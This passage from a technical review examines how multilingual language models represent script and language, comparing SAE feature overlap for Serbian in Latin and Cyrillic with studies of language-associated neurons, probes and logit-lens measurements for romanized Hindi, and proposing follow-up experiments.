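| Same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 | 73% |
| Serbian original in one script, its paraphrase in the other | 0.47 | 64% |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 | 44% |
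| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 | 32% |

Karne also repeated the main test on different wording, comparing each paraphrase in Latin script with the same paraphrase in Cyrillic. The result was 0.59, almost the same as for the originals.

The averages hide a large effect of model size:

| Pair of Serbian sentences | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
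| Original and paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated sentences, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

In the smallest model, overlap is only 0.08 higher for the same sentence in two scripts than for two unrelated sentences, so very little of the overlap comes from the sentence itself. In the largest model, the difference is 0.44. Verma and colleagues also found more overlap in their larger Llama model than in their smaller one.

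Karne stresses that changing the script alters the active features less than paraphrasing within one script. This holds for the overall averages (an overlap of 0.58 against 0.54) and in the three larger models. In the 270M model the opposite is true, and in the 1B model the two changes have about the same effect. The comparison also depends on how freely the paraphrases reword the originals, since a paraphrase that replaced only one word would probably overlap much more.

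A model could have learned to match the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence by seeing both in training, for example on a website that publishes in both scripts. Karne therefore compared originals in one script with paraphrases in the other, a combination that rarely occurs in training data. The overlap of 0.47 makes it unlikely that the models had only memorized sentence pairs. They may still have learned which Latin and Cyrillic words correspond, but this does not weaken the result, because a unit can follow a language across scripts only if the model has learned such links.

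### What script alone contributes

Two unrelated Serbian sentences have no meaning in common, so the features they share must respond to something else, such as the language, the script or the position in the sentence. Karne's appendix gives these overlaps for each model. Averaged over the five models, they fill the same kind of four-cell table as Hindi, romanized Hindi, Marathi and English:

| Unrelated sentences | Same script | Different script |
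|---|---|---|
| **Both Serbian** | 0.310 | 0.285 |
| **Serbian and English** | 0.193 | 0.185 |

Sharing a language raises the overlap by 0.10 to 0.12, and sharing a script raises it by less than 0.03. For unrelated Serbian sentences in the same script, the overlap is 0.31. Karne's main text gives an average of about 0.28 that also includes English, and using that figure would suggest that script has no effect.

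The effect of script shrinks as the models grow. In the 270M model, unrelated Serbian sentences in the same script score 0.06 higher than those in different scripts. In the 12B and 27B models, the difference is less than 0.01. The large models therefore seem to have few features that are active at the end of nearly every Latin Serbian sentence and inactive at the end of Cyrillic ones. If they had many, two unrelated Latin sentences would share them and a Latin-Cyrillic pair would not.

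Yet changing the script of a single sentence changes about 21% of its active features in the 27B model. Most of these must be active on only some sentences. For example, a feature that responds to the Latin spelling *knjižare* ("bookshop") becomes inactive when the word is written in Cyrillic, but two unrelated sentences would rarely share it anyway. So in the larger models, the effect of script is spread over many features for particular content rather than concentrated in a few features for the alphabet as a whole.

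These differences are small, and each model's average comes from only 30 pairs per comparison, so the exact values are not very reliable. The decline with model size is more convincing because it appears at every step from 270M to 27B.

### Script, wording, language and meaning

In June, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) repeated the comparison with better material and added Russian. Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, which supplies professional translations into Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic. A program converted the Serbian text to Latin letters. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote English paraphrases and translated them into Serbian and Russian. Native speakers checked all the paraphrases and corrected 4% of the English, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian.

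Karne again used Gemma 3 27B and the last token, but this time he recorded every layer and used a smaller SAE with 16,384 features. Each comparison changes a different property of the text:

| What differs | Pair | Mean Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
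| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Script, wording, language and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

At layer 31, in the middle of the network, about 22 features are active on each text. For sets that size, a similarity of 0.73 would mean that about 19 features stay active when the script changes and three are replaced. The English sentence and its Russian paraphrase would share about 13 features, compared with five for unrelated sentences. Karne takes this difference in similarity, 0.39 against 0.13, as evidence that some features respond to meaning, since the paired sentences have almost nothing else in common. Shared names, numbers and punctuation are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

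Comparing languages is less controlled than comparing scripts because a translation uses different words, so part of the drop to 0.50 may reflect wording. Serbian and Russian are also related, so a more distant language in Cyrillic would probably overlap less with Serbian. Karne measured the effect of wording in English, which models handle best, so the gap between 0.63 for wording and 0.73 for script may partly reflect a difference between English and Serbian.

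The values also depend heavily on the SAE and the model. When Karne reran the comparisons with 262,000 features instead of 16,384, the overlap fell for all four properties, although their order stayed the same. This may help explain why the March study, whose SAEs had 65,536 features, found an overlap of only 0.65 between scripts in the same 27B model. The March study also used sentences about half as long and covered fewer layers.

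In Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from a different research group, the average similarity between the two Serbian scripts was 0.48. Karne reports that the script comparison still had the highest overlap of the four. But paraphrases ranged from 0.4 to 0.6 across the layers, so in this model changing the script may affect the features almost as much as rewording does. The lower value matters for the comparison with Verma and colleagues because they also used Llama models.

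Cyrillic Serbian took about 14% more tokens than Latin Serbian in the June study, a bigger difference than in March. Pairs with a larger difference in token count overlapped slightly less, but that difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap.

### What the last token can hide

Both studies record features only at the last token, which in the June study was probably a punctuation mark in nearly every case. The complete FLORES+ sentences that Karne prints in English end in a full stop, sometimes followed by a quotation mark, and converting between the Serbian scripts leaves punctuation unchanged.

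In the March study, Karne writes that the Latin and Cyrillic versions share no tokens. This cannot be literally true if both end in a full stop, but he may have meant only the words. The paper does not print the Serbian sentences, so readers cannot check.

The comparison with unrelated sentences corrects for features that respond to full stops. Such features raise both scores, so they cannot by themselves explain the gap between 0.58 and 0.28.

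The baseline also uses the last token, so it does not correct for the choice of position. At a full stop, the model starts from the same vector in both scripts, and information about the rest of the sentence arrives through the attention blocks. At a word, it starts from different vectors, so the features active on *knjižare* and књижаре may differ much more than those active at the end of the sentence.

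Besides meaning, the two versions of one sentence share digits, commas, word order and approximate length, which unrelated sentences do not. In June, Karne matched the lengths of unrelated sentences to within three words. The March comparison between an original in one script and a paraphrase in the other removes more of these similarities, so its 0.47 is better evidence for shared meaning than the higher 0.58.

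Karne chose the last token because it gave the clearest results. In the June study he also tried averaging over all tokens. The four properties kept the same order, but the results varied erratically from layer to layer. When he used each feature's highest value at any token, nearly all the sets looked alike. That the order held under averaging suggests the full stop is not solely responsible for the finding. A more direct test would be to rerun the comparison without full stops, or to record the features at the last token of every word.

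### Feature labels that miss Serbian

In the June study, Karne also asked whether a feature labeled with a topic responds to that topic in Serbian. The labels come from directories of SAE features, such as Neuronpedia. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short label, such as "mice" or "political leaders".

He picked features that were active on both an English sentence and the Russian paraphrase of that sentence, and kept those whose labels described content rather than spelling or language. He then recorded how often each feature was inactive on other versions of the same sentence. This is a fixed-set design, since the selection uses English and Russian and the test uses Serbian. Averaged over four layers, the miss rates were:

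| Version of the sentence | Features that were inactive |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 10.1% |
| Russian original | 15.3% |
| Serbian, Latin | 22.2% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 26.1% |

The same features were inactive roughly 77% to 96% of the time on unrelated sentences, depending on layer and language. Most of them therefore respond to something in the content, and most do so in both Serbian scripts.

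One feature labelled "mice" was active on the English, Russian and Latin Serbian versions of a sentence about formerly diabetic mice, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. Conversely, a feature labelled "ceremony" was active on a Cyrillic sentence about people watching a ceremony on large screens in Rome, but not on its Latin version. Cyrillic had the higher miss rate in every topic Karne examined, so names are unlikely to be the main cause.

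Karne suggests that the miss rates depend on the amount of training text, which is probably largest for English and smallest for Cyrillic Serbian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is good evidence for this, because the language and wording are the same. The gap between Serbian and the other languages is harder to interpret. Karne chose the features using English and Russian texts, and the English paraphrase and Russian original are rewordings of those texts, so the low miss rates in those languages partly result from how he chose the features.

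This choice also means that the miss rates can't show how many features are bound to one script. Every selected feature had already been active in both English, which uses Latin letters, and Russian, which uses Cyrillic, so features that respond only to Latin text were excluded. The results do show that features active in both alphabets usually carry over to Serbian, though somewhat less often in the rarer script.

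The labels are imprecise as well as less reliable in Serbian, and either problem can cause a miss. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and judged that the label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but that the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the remaining cases, the feature had been active on English and Russian sentences that also lacked the concept.

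### Why the Serbian and Hindi results can both hold

The same model could produce both findings. Suppose a Serbian sentence in Latin script activates 22 features, 20 that respond to its topic, grammar or punctuation and two that respond only to Serbian in Latin script. Rewriting the sentence in Cyrillic keeps the 20 active and replaces the other two with two features for Cyrillic Serbian.

Karne's measure compares the full sets, which share 20 of 24 distinct features, giving a Jaccard similarity of 0.83. A measure restricted to language-associated features compares two features with two different ones and gives a similarity of 0. Both results describe the same change, but the first measure covers everything the model represents about the sentence, while the second covers only the small part that distinguishes Serbian from other languages.

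The numbers in the example are realistic. If layer 31 is typical, about three of 22 features changed with the script in the June study. Earlier work with SAE-LAPE found only about two language-specific features per language in each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. Karne could therefore have found high overlap even if every Serbian-specific feature had changed with the script.

The results for unrelated sentences make a complete change less likely, at least in the larger Gemma models. In the example, two Latin sentences on different topics would share the two features for Latin Serbian, but a Latin and a Cyrillic sentence would not. If each sentence activated 50 features, the share of features in common would be four percentage points higher for the Latin pair than for the mixed pair. In the March study's 27B model, the difference was only about half a point.

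One possible reason is that Gemma 3 uses mostly the same Serbian features for both scripts, perhaps because its training data included plenty of each. Another is that it has separate features for each script, but they are active on words and not at the end of the sentence. Verma and colleagues' selection covers all tokens, so it could include such a feature, but Karne would miss it if it was inactive at every full stop.

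The studies differ in several other ways that could also affect the overlap:

| | Verma and colleagues | Karne |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Lists of units selected as language-associated | All SAE features active on a sentence |
| Basis of each set | All sentences in a language | One sentence |
| Position | All tokens | Last token |
| Part of the model | Feed-forward blocks | Hidden state after each layer, which includes the output of attention blocks |
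| Models | Llama 3 and Gemma 2, 1B to 9B | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Units | Neurons and SAE features | SAE features only |
| Second script | Romanization by rule, unfamiliar in many languages | Latin or Cyrillic Serbian, both in everyday use |
| Baseline | Shuffled word order; English lists | Unrelated sentences |

The most important difference is probably selection. LAPE excludes features that are active on many languages, which removes most of the topic and grammar features that raise Karne's overlap. Karne's measure also avoids the problems of re-selection, because it uses only the two sentences being compared.

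Karne's own explanation is familiarity. He argues that romanized text is largely artificial, so testing with it changes the script and makes the spelling unnatural at the same time. Given the translation scores, this argument is strong for Bengali or Marathi but weaker for Russian. Still, a model could understand romanized Russian and lack a well-trained unit that marks it as Russian.

The choice of model and SAE clearly affects the size of the overlap, since Karne's own result fell from 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.48 in Llama 3.1 8B. But it probably cannot explain the whole disagreement, because a similarity of 0.48 still means that about 65% of each set appears in the other, compared with about 40% of each list in Llama-3-8B. These percentages measure different things, though, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

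The result may also depend on which part of the model is measured. The hidden state that Karne measured includes what the attention blocks and earlier layers have added, so it can be similar for two scripts even if they activate different feed-forward units.

Both findings are therefore consistent with a model that has a shared representation of a sentence's meaning and separate units for its written form. They are also consistent with a model that shares its Serbian units across two familiar scripts but has no comparable units for romanized Hindi. We cannot distinguish these possibilities from the two studies, because Verma and colleagues did not include Serbian and Karne did not select units for their response to Serbian.

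### The missing experiment

The most direct test is to select Serbian-associated units in each script separately and measure them in the other script. Croatian and Russian are the natural comparisons. Croatian is a very close relative of Serbian and uses the same alphabet as Latin Serbian, according to Interscript's *alalc-srp-Cyrl-Latn-2013*, an online conversion table for Serbian. Russian is a more distant relative but shares most of its alphabet with Cyrillic Serbian.

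The experiment would have four steps:

1. Choose a fixed comparison set, such as English, Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Kazakh. Kazakh is unrelated to Serbian but usually appears in Cyrillic, so it helps to keep general Cyrillic detectors off the Serbian list, just as English and Spanish do for Latin detectors.
2. Add Cyrillic Serbian to the set and select the units for it. Then replace it with Latin Serbian and select again with the same numerical cut-offs. If both versions were in the set at once, a unit that responded equally to both would look less selective than one that responded to a single script.
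3. Measure every selected unit on new sentences in Cyrillic Serbian, Latin Serbian, Croatian and Russian. The sentences should be translations of each other.
4. In the same model and with the same SAE, compute Karne's overlap between whole sentences, both at the last token and at the end of each word.

Croatian and Russian stay out of the comparison set because LAPE might otherwise discard units that respond to Serbian and a close relative. As test languages, they help identify what each unit follows:

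| What the unit follows | Cyrillic Serbian | Latin Serbian | Croatian (Latin) | Russian (Cyrillic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language that Serbian and Croatian share | active | active | active | inactive |
| Specifically Serbian words or forms | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| Slavic languages in general | active | active | active | active |
| The shared language, but only in Latin letters | inactive | active | active | inactive |
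| Serbian, but only in Cyrillic letters | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Cyrillic letters | active | inactive | inactive | active |

Croatian is a particularly important comparison for units from the Latin list, which may owe their role mainly to Croatian training text. If a unit is inactive on Cyrillic Serbian but as active on Croatian as on Latin Serbian, there is little reason to call it a Serbian unit. Russian is the equivalent comparison for the Cyrillic list, where a unit could respond to letter sequences that are common in both Serbian and Russian.

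The outcome would show which difference between the studies matters most. Suppose the two Serbian lists share few units and the units on each list become inactive in the other script, while whole sentences still overlap strongly. Then the way units are selected explains the contrast between the studies, and language-associated units depend on script even when both scripts are familiar. If most of the selected units stay active in both scripts, the low overlap for Hindi more likely comes from unfamiliar romanization or from re-selecting the units. If whole sentences overlap strongly at the full stop but only weakly at the words, Karne's high figures depend on where he measured.

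The experiment should include neurons as well as SAE features. Karne studied only SAE features, so his results do not show whether the neurons that started the debate respond to Serbian in both scripts.

A simpler test would apply Karne's method to Hindi. A researcher could record every feature active on the original and romanized versions of Verma and colleagues' Hindi sentences, then compare the overlap between versions with the overlap between unrelated Hindi sentences. High overlap between versions would mean that the models represent much of the same content in both, even though the selected units differ. Low overlap would suggest that the unfamiliar spelling is responsible, and the researcher could then test whether the more natural, everyday romanizations in Dakshina increase it.

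## Where in the layers script and language separate

The overlap figures for Hindi, Russian and Serbian are totals for a whole model or averages over several layers, so they don't show how the overlap between a language's two scripts changes from layer to layer. The usual account of multilingual models has three stages. Tang and colleagues suggest that the bottom layers convert text from any language into a common form close to a well-resourced language such as English. The middle layers then process the meaning, and the top layers convert the result into words of the required language. On this account, Devanagari and romanized Hindi should look different in the first layers, similar in the middle and different again at the end.

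The way a language model works almost guarantees that the two spellings are represented differently in the first and last layers. They enter as different tokens, so the first layer receives different vectors. At the end, the model scores every possible next token by comparing its final state with a vector for that token, so a state that favours Devanagari tokens must differ from one that favours Latin ones. Experiments can show how large these differences are and which parts of the model carry them, but whether the representations differ at all is an open question only in the middle layers.

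Researchers have used several measures, which can disagree without any of them being wrong:

| Measure | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Overlap of selected units | Whether the selection picks the same language-associated units in both scripts |
| Language-associated neurons per layer | At what depth neurons respond to only a few languages |
| Linear probe | Whether a weighted sum of activations can tell the scripts apart |
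| Cosine similarity | Whether the activation vectors for the two scripts point in nearly the same direction |
| Fisher ratio | Whether the gap between scripts is large compared with the differences among sentences in one script |
| Logit lens | Which token the model would produce if it stopped at that layer |

### Selected units overlap most in the middle

Verma and colleagues compared their native and romanized lists layer by layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average Jaccard similarity for neurons peaks at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16, while the similarity for SAE features stays low at every depth. In Gemma-2-2B, both neurons and SAE features overlap more in the middle layers than at the ends. In the two larger models, they report only a slight rise in overlap in the middle layers.

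The peak in Llama-3.2-1B is too high to be chance. By the earlier estimate, each language has about 180 selected neurons out of about 6,550 candidates. If the selected neurons and the candidates are both spread evenly over the layers, two random lists for one layer would have a similarity of about 0.01. Even if a third of the language's neurons were in layer 9, the similarity expected by chance would be only about 0.08.

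The exact height of the peak is less certain. If the neurons are spread evenly across layers, each language has about 11 per layer. Two lists of 11 that share five neurons have a similarity of 0.29, and sharing one more raises it to 0.38. Averaging over languages reduces this noise, but if the average includes Spanish, whose text hardly changed, it overstates the overlap for the languages that did change script.

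Verma and colleagues argue that different tokens can explain why overlap is low in the early layers but not why it stays low in the middle layers. They conclude that the model keeps parallel, script-specific subspaces throughout. Their measure, LAPE, can't establish this because it leaves out any neurons that the middle layers use for many languages.

The flat curve for SAE features in Llama-3.2-1B is also hard to interpret, because the lists of SAE features can be very short and each layer has a separately trained autoencoder. SAE overlap rises in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, so the flat curve may reflect Llama's autoencoders or the selection thresholds rather than a general property of multilingual models.

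Karne's first Serbian study does not show at which layer the two scripts are closest, because he measured three or four layers per model (such as layers 12, 24, 31 and 41 of the 12B model) but published only the averages over layers. He did find that at every layer he tested, within English, Latin Serbian and Cyrillic Serbian, a sentence shared more features on average with its paraphrase than with an unrelated sentence. The features therefore respond to content at all of these layers, but each comparison was within one script.

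### Language neurons sit deeper in newer models

If the three stages use dedicated neurons, language-associated neurons should be common in the first and last layers and rare in between. Tang and colleagues found this pattern in the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers. The second layer contains about 30% of the language-associated neurons, while layers 5 to 47 together contain only about 19%. The number per layer then rises gradually, and each of the last four layers has more than 1,000.

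In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov and colleagues found only small early peaks in the number of language neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, these peaks are around layers 3 to 4 and 8 to 9. The neurons cluster in layers 17 to 28, with the highest counts in layers 27 and 28. Those for Germanic languages are concentrated around layers 24 to 26, and those for Chinese and Tibetan are the most concentrated in the deep layers. Mistral-Nemo and two Aya models show similar patterns.

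No experiment in the two papers explains the difference. One possible cause is vocabulary size, which is 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 and about 128,000 in Llama 3.1. A model with a smaller vocabulary receives more words in fragments, and its early layers may need more neurons to assemble the fragments of each language. This explanation is less convincing for Hindi, because Llama 3's tokenizer still splits Devanagari into very small pieces.

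The selection method could contribute too. Tang and colleagues compared seven languages, including only two Romance languages, French and Spanish. A neuron that responds to letter sequences common in Romance languages is active on two languages in that set, but on more in a set of 21. The larger set would therefore remove such neurons from the list, and the early layers would lose the most if most of these neurons are there. Both teams also applied one activity threshold to the whole model, so layers whose neurons fire less often contribute fewer neurons, however selective those neurons are. Running both models with the same languages, text and thresholds would separate these explanations.

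A layer can carry information about script even if it has no language-associated neurons. Token vectors already differ between scripts when they enter the first layer, and later layers can pass this difference on without dedicated neurons. To detect this difference, researchers need to measure the hidden state, the vector that each layer passes to the next.

### Measuring the gap between two scripts

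In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues did this with 900 pairs of native-script and romanized sentences in Hindi and Arabic. They studied the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and the 8B and 32B versions of Aya-Expanse, a model family built for multilingual use. In each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a sentence (mean-pooling) to get one vector *h* per sentence, then applied three measures.

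**Probe accuracy.** A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of *h* and converts it into a probability:

P(native script) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. With equal numbers of native-script and romanized sentences, random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

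**Cosine similarity.** This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths.

**Fisher ratio.** Along a single direction, it is

F = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages for the two scripts and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations within each script. If the averages are 2 and 4 and both standard deviations are 1, the ratio is 2. If the standard deviations are 4, the same gap gives a ratio of only 0.125.

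Cosine similarity and probe accuracy can lead to very different conclusions about how separate two scripts are. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, the first for content and the second for script, and the average vectors are (10, 1) for Devanagari and (10, −1) for Latin. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, which suggests the scripts are represented almost identically. But if the second coordinate varies little between sentences in the same script, a probe can identify the script from its sign without error.

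The Fisher ratio depends on which coordinates it includes. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 for the script coordinate and 5 for the content coordinate, the ratio is 200 along the script coordinate alone but 0.08 when the calculation adds up both. *The Latin Substrate* gives no formula, so it is unclear which version produced its curves.

In both Llama models, probe accuracy rises from near chance in the early layers to near 100% in the later ones. Cosine similarity between the scripts falls with depth, and the Fisher ratio peaks late. In both Aya models, cosine similarity and the Fisher ratio change with depth in the same way, but probe accuracy is high in most layers. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues conclude that scripts become increasingly separable in the upper layers.

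The late increase supports the last stage of the three-stage account. But the account also predicts that the two scripts start out dissimilar and become more alike towards the middle layers. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues report only that cosine similarity decreases with depth, so their measurements show no clear sign of the first stage.

### Why do the early probes fail?

The near-chance accuracy in the early Llama layers is surprising because the model receives entirely different tokens in the two scripts. Counting Devanagari tokens would be enough to tell the two versions apart almost perfectly. The first layer is unlikely to have removed this information, so the measurement may have missed it.

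Mean-pooling, or averaging over a sentence's token vectors, preserves the kind of difference between scripts that a linear probe detects. Suppose a weighted sum of a token vector's coordinates is positive for every Devanagari token and negative for every Latin one. Its average is then positive over a Devanagari sentence and negative over a Latin one. Tokens that both versions share, such as full stops and digits, move the two averages closer together but rarely enough to reverse their order. Such a weighted sum very probably exists in Llama 3.1 8B because each vector has 4,096 coordinates. Averaging also helps by reducing the random variation between individual words.

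Experiments on a speech model provide evidence that mean-pooling need not hide script. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (Shim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Whisper's encoder processes the audio, and its decoder, which works like a language model, writes the transcript. The researchers prompted Whisper large-v2 to transcribe Serbian in Latin or Cyrillic script and Mandarin in Traditional or Simplified characters. They averaged the decoder's activations over the tokens, as Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues did.

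They built a probe for each layer, with no further training, by averaging the activations of 50 examples per script and subtracting one average from the other. They then classified new examples by their position along the resulting direction. The scripts were linearly separable in every decoder layer, including the first. Whisper differs from Llama in many ways, but this result makes mean-pooling alone an unlikely explanation.

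A badly set up probe can score 50% on perfectly separable data. Shim and colleagues centre the activations before classifying them, by subtracting the overall average. Suppose one coordinate is always 10 for Latin text and 12 for Cyrillic. The direction from Latin to Cyrillic is +2, and multiplying it by the raw values gives 20 and 24. Both are positive, so a probe with its boundary at zero labels every sentence Cyrillic. After centring, the values are −1 and +1, and the same probe labels every sentence correctly. An ordinary linear probe can make this correction through its constant *b*, but only if it has one and training adjusts it enough.

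Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues don't say how they trained their probes or whether they tested them on new sentences. This also matters for the Aya models, where they suggest that the high accuracy in most layers probably reflects overfitting, meaning that the probes memorized their training examples and would do badly on new ones. Each language has at most 1,800 vectors, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions a probe can almost always fit that many perfectly, even if their labels are random.

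But overfitting produces high accuracy only when researchers score the probe on its training sentences. If they did so here, the early Llama probes should also have scored well, since they could have memorized the answers too. A simpler reading is that the Aya probes detect a real difference between the scripts, as expected from the different tokens, and that the Llama probes are the anomaly.

Probe accuracy may rise with depth only because activations are smaller in early layers, even if every layer contains the same information about script. If the scripts differ by 0.01 in an early layer and by 1 in a late one, the early probe needs weights 100 times as large to separate them equally well. Many training methods penalize the squares of the weights, so the early probe's penalty would be 10,000 times as large. Stopping training early has a similar effect. A difference in activation scale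 between Llama and Aya could also explain why their probes behave differently.

This explanation works for the probes but not for cosine similarity or the Fisher ratio, because multiplying all activations in a layer by 100 leaves both measures unchanged.

A single token with very large activations could distort all three measures. In some language models, the marker that opens every text is such a token. Its state is the same for every sentence in either script, because tokens in these models receive information only from earlier positions. If the marker has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate and the other tokens are near zero there, the sentence average in that coordinate is about 50 for a text of 20 tokens and about 20 for a text of 50.

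A gap of 2 between the scripts is small compared with this variation. The cosine similarity would be close to 1 because the same coordinate dominates both vectors, and a Fisher ratio over all coordinates would be low because sentences differ in length. If later layers reduced the marker's activations, the scripts would seem to move apart even if the difference between them stayed the same. The paper doesn't say whether the averages include this marker. The marker's activations also take a few layers to grow, so it may not explain a failure in the first layer.

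Scale, probe training and the dominant token all remain hypotheses for the low accuracy in early layers. Researchers could test them by repeating the probes without the opening marker, giving every coordinate the same average and spread, and scoring the probes on new sentences. A classifier that only counts tokens would provide a baseline, and one trained on shuffled labels would reveal overfitting. Without these tests, the low accuracy is weak evidence that early layers lack information about script.

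### Language families early, sound systems late

Verma and colleagues also ran their lang2vec test separately for each layer. The test predicts properties of a language from a unit's average activation. For SAE features in Llama-3.2-1B, language family is predictable from the early layers, while the sound system becomes predictable mainly in the deepest ones. The order is the same for neurons and in Gemma-2-2B. Verma and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model builds linguistic abstraction gradually.

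The early result for language family may reflect only script, since a Cyrillic detector also picks out the only two Slavic languages in the set. Repeating the test with all languages in Latin script would remove this cue, but related languages would still have similar words.

The late-layer result for sound systems may not reflect more abstract representations either. The deep layers of newer models contain most of the highly selective neurons, and with so few languages, some of these will match a phonological property by chance. Scoring the same neurons on languages left out of the whole analysis would show whether they represent anything about sounds.

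The results also depend on whether the units are neurons or SAE features. In Llama, SAE features predict the properties better in the early layers, but neurons predict them better in the deeper layers. In Gemma, neurons predict language family and syntax better at nearly all depths, while SAE features predict the sound system better. A curve by layer can therefore reflect what the autoencoder preserves as well as what the model represents.

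One comparison, between Llama and Gemma, is consistent with a first stage tied to the input. The two models' neuron scores differ widely in the early layers, especially for the sound system, and become much more alike with depth. Verma and colleagues suggest that architecture and tokenizer shape the early layers, while later layers converge on similar abstractions. They did not test this by changing only the tokenizer.

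### Reading a script and preparing to write one

At each position in a text, a language model has just read one token and is predicting the next. In ordinary Hindi text, both tokens are usually in Devanagari, so an active neuron may be responding to the token just read or helping to predict the next one. This ambiguity affects every measure computed on plain text, including LAPE, the overlap of selected units and the mean-pooled probes. The late separation in *The Latin Substrate* could therefore come from predicting the next token, even though the model was only reading.

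Shim and colleagues infer that Whisper's first decoder layer already reveals which script the transcript will use. But they chose the script with a written prompt, such as the Serbian for "This is a Serbian sentence" in Latin or Cyrillic letters. The decoder also receives each word it has already written, and they averaged activations over the transcript. The first layer could therefore be detecting letters it has just received. A stricter test would omit the prompt and measure the decoder's activations before it writes its first word.

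The logit lens comes closer to measuring preparation for output, because it applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate layer. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov and colleagues used it with six simple questions in each of 21 languages and identified the language of each layer's output with a classifier. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo, tokens in the expected language appear mainly in layers 25 to 30. In the Aya models, they appear weakly throughout and peak near the end, while English appears in almost all layers.

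These results match the late position of the language neurons, but they are weaker evidence about the early layers. A layer can carry information about Devanagari in a form that the final scoring step cannot decode. *The Latin Substrate* warns that logit-lens readings are poorly calibrated, especially in the early layers, and limits its analysis to the last ten layers. The classifier must also assign a language to every output, even a meaningless fragment. It may mistake romanized pieces of Hindi for English or another Latin-script language, which would exaggerate the role of English.

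Both *RomanLens* and *The Latin Substrate* decode romanized fragments of a word from upper layers before the native-script version appears. *RomanLens* also compares translation into romanized and native scripts, for example when Llama 2 13B translates the French word for "flower" into Malayalam. The target word typically becomes readable one or two layers earlier when the output is romanized. The source word is the same in both cases, which suggests that part of the upper layers' processing is specific to the output script. But the five worked examples in each prompt also change script, so the input is not quite constant.

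A cleaner experiment would vary the script of the prompt and the script of the reply independently. A researcher could ask the same Hindi question in either script and add an English instruction that specifies the script of the answer. The measurement should come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Two kinds of unit that look the same on ordinary text would then behave differently:

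| Question | Required answer | Unit that responds to Devanagari input | Unit that prepares Devanagari output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | Devanagari | active | active |
| Devanagari | Latin | active | inactive |
| Latin | Devanagari | inactive | active |
| Latin | Latin | inactive | inactive |

Ordinary text provides only the first and last rows. If the three-stage account is right, units of the first kind should be mostly in the early layers and units of the second kind mostly in the late ones. Placing the English instruction after the question would keep the last token the same in all four cases, so its spelling could not affect the result.

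### How far the three-stage account holds

The evidence is strongest for a script-bound output stage. Measurements of language-associated neurons, cosine similarity, the Fisher ratio and logit-lens results all change in the later layers. In versions of Llama 3.1 8B, *Language Arithmetics* finds most of its language neurons in the second half of the model, and *The Latin Substrate* finds the two scripts furthest apart in the later layers. Neither study shows that the language neurons cause the separation.

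The evidence that the earliest layers are tied to script is weaker than one might expect, given that different scripts produce different tokens. The largest Llama 2 model has thousands of language-associated neurons near the bottom, but newer models have few there. The newer models may still represent script in these layers, because the difference could remain in the token vectors, where counting selective neurons cannot detect it.

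For the middle layers, the most direct evidence of sharing comes from *RomanLens*. The researchers gave a model a prompt to translate one word, such as "elephant", and copied its hidden states at that word, from a chosen layer upwards, into a prompt about another word, such as "sun". If the model then favoured the word for "elephant", the copied states carried the concept. The researchers report that models encode concepts similarly whether the original word is in native or Roman script. This supports a shared representation of meaning more directly than similar activations do, because the model uses the copied states.

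A model can share meaning across scripts and still keep track of the script. A hidden state can be the sum of a part for the content and a smaller part for the script, as in the example with two coordinates. The content part would then work the same way for both spellings, and a probe could still identify the script. This description fits both Whisper's decoder, where script is separable at every depth, and the Aya models, where probes are accurate in most layers.

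The middle layers are therefore better described as sharing content than as free of script. Verma and colleagues' results are compatible with this because they cover only units that respond to a few languages. Applying Karne's whole-sentence comparison to romanized Hindi in every layer, for both neurons and SAE features, would show how much of the middle layers is shared.

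## Changing the units to see what they control

A unit can be active on every Hindi sentence and still have little effect on the model's predictions, because later layers may make little use of its output or other units may supply the same information. The overlap between two lists of units therefore can't show how the units in either list affect predictions.

Le and Li (2026) found a large gap between neurons' activity and their function in *CRANE*. They set size-matched groups of neurons in Llama 2 7B to zero and gave the model multiple-choice questions in three languages. Each cell below shows the percentage of correct answers in a language after they zeroed the neurons chosen for that language.

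| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
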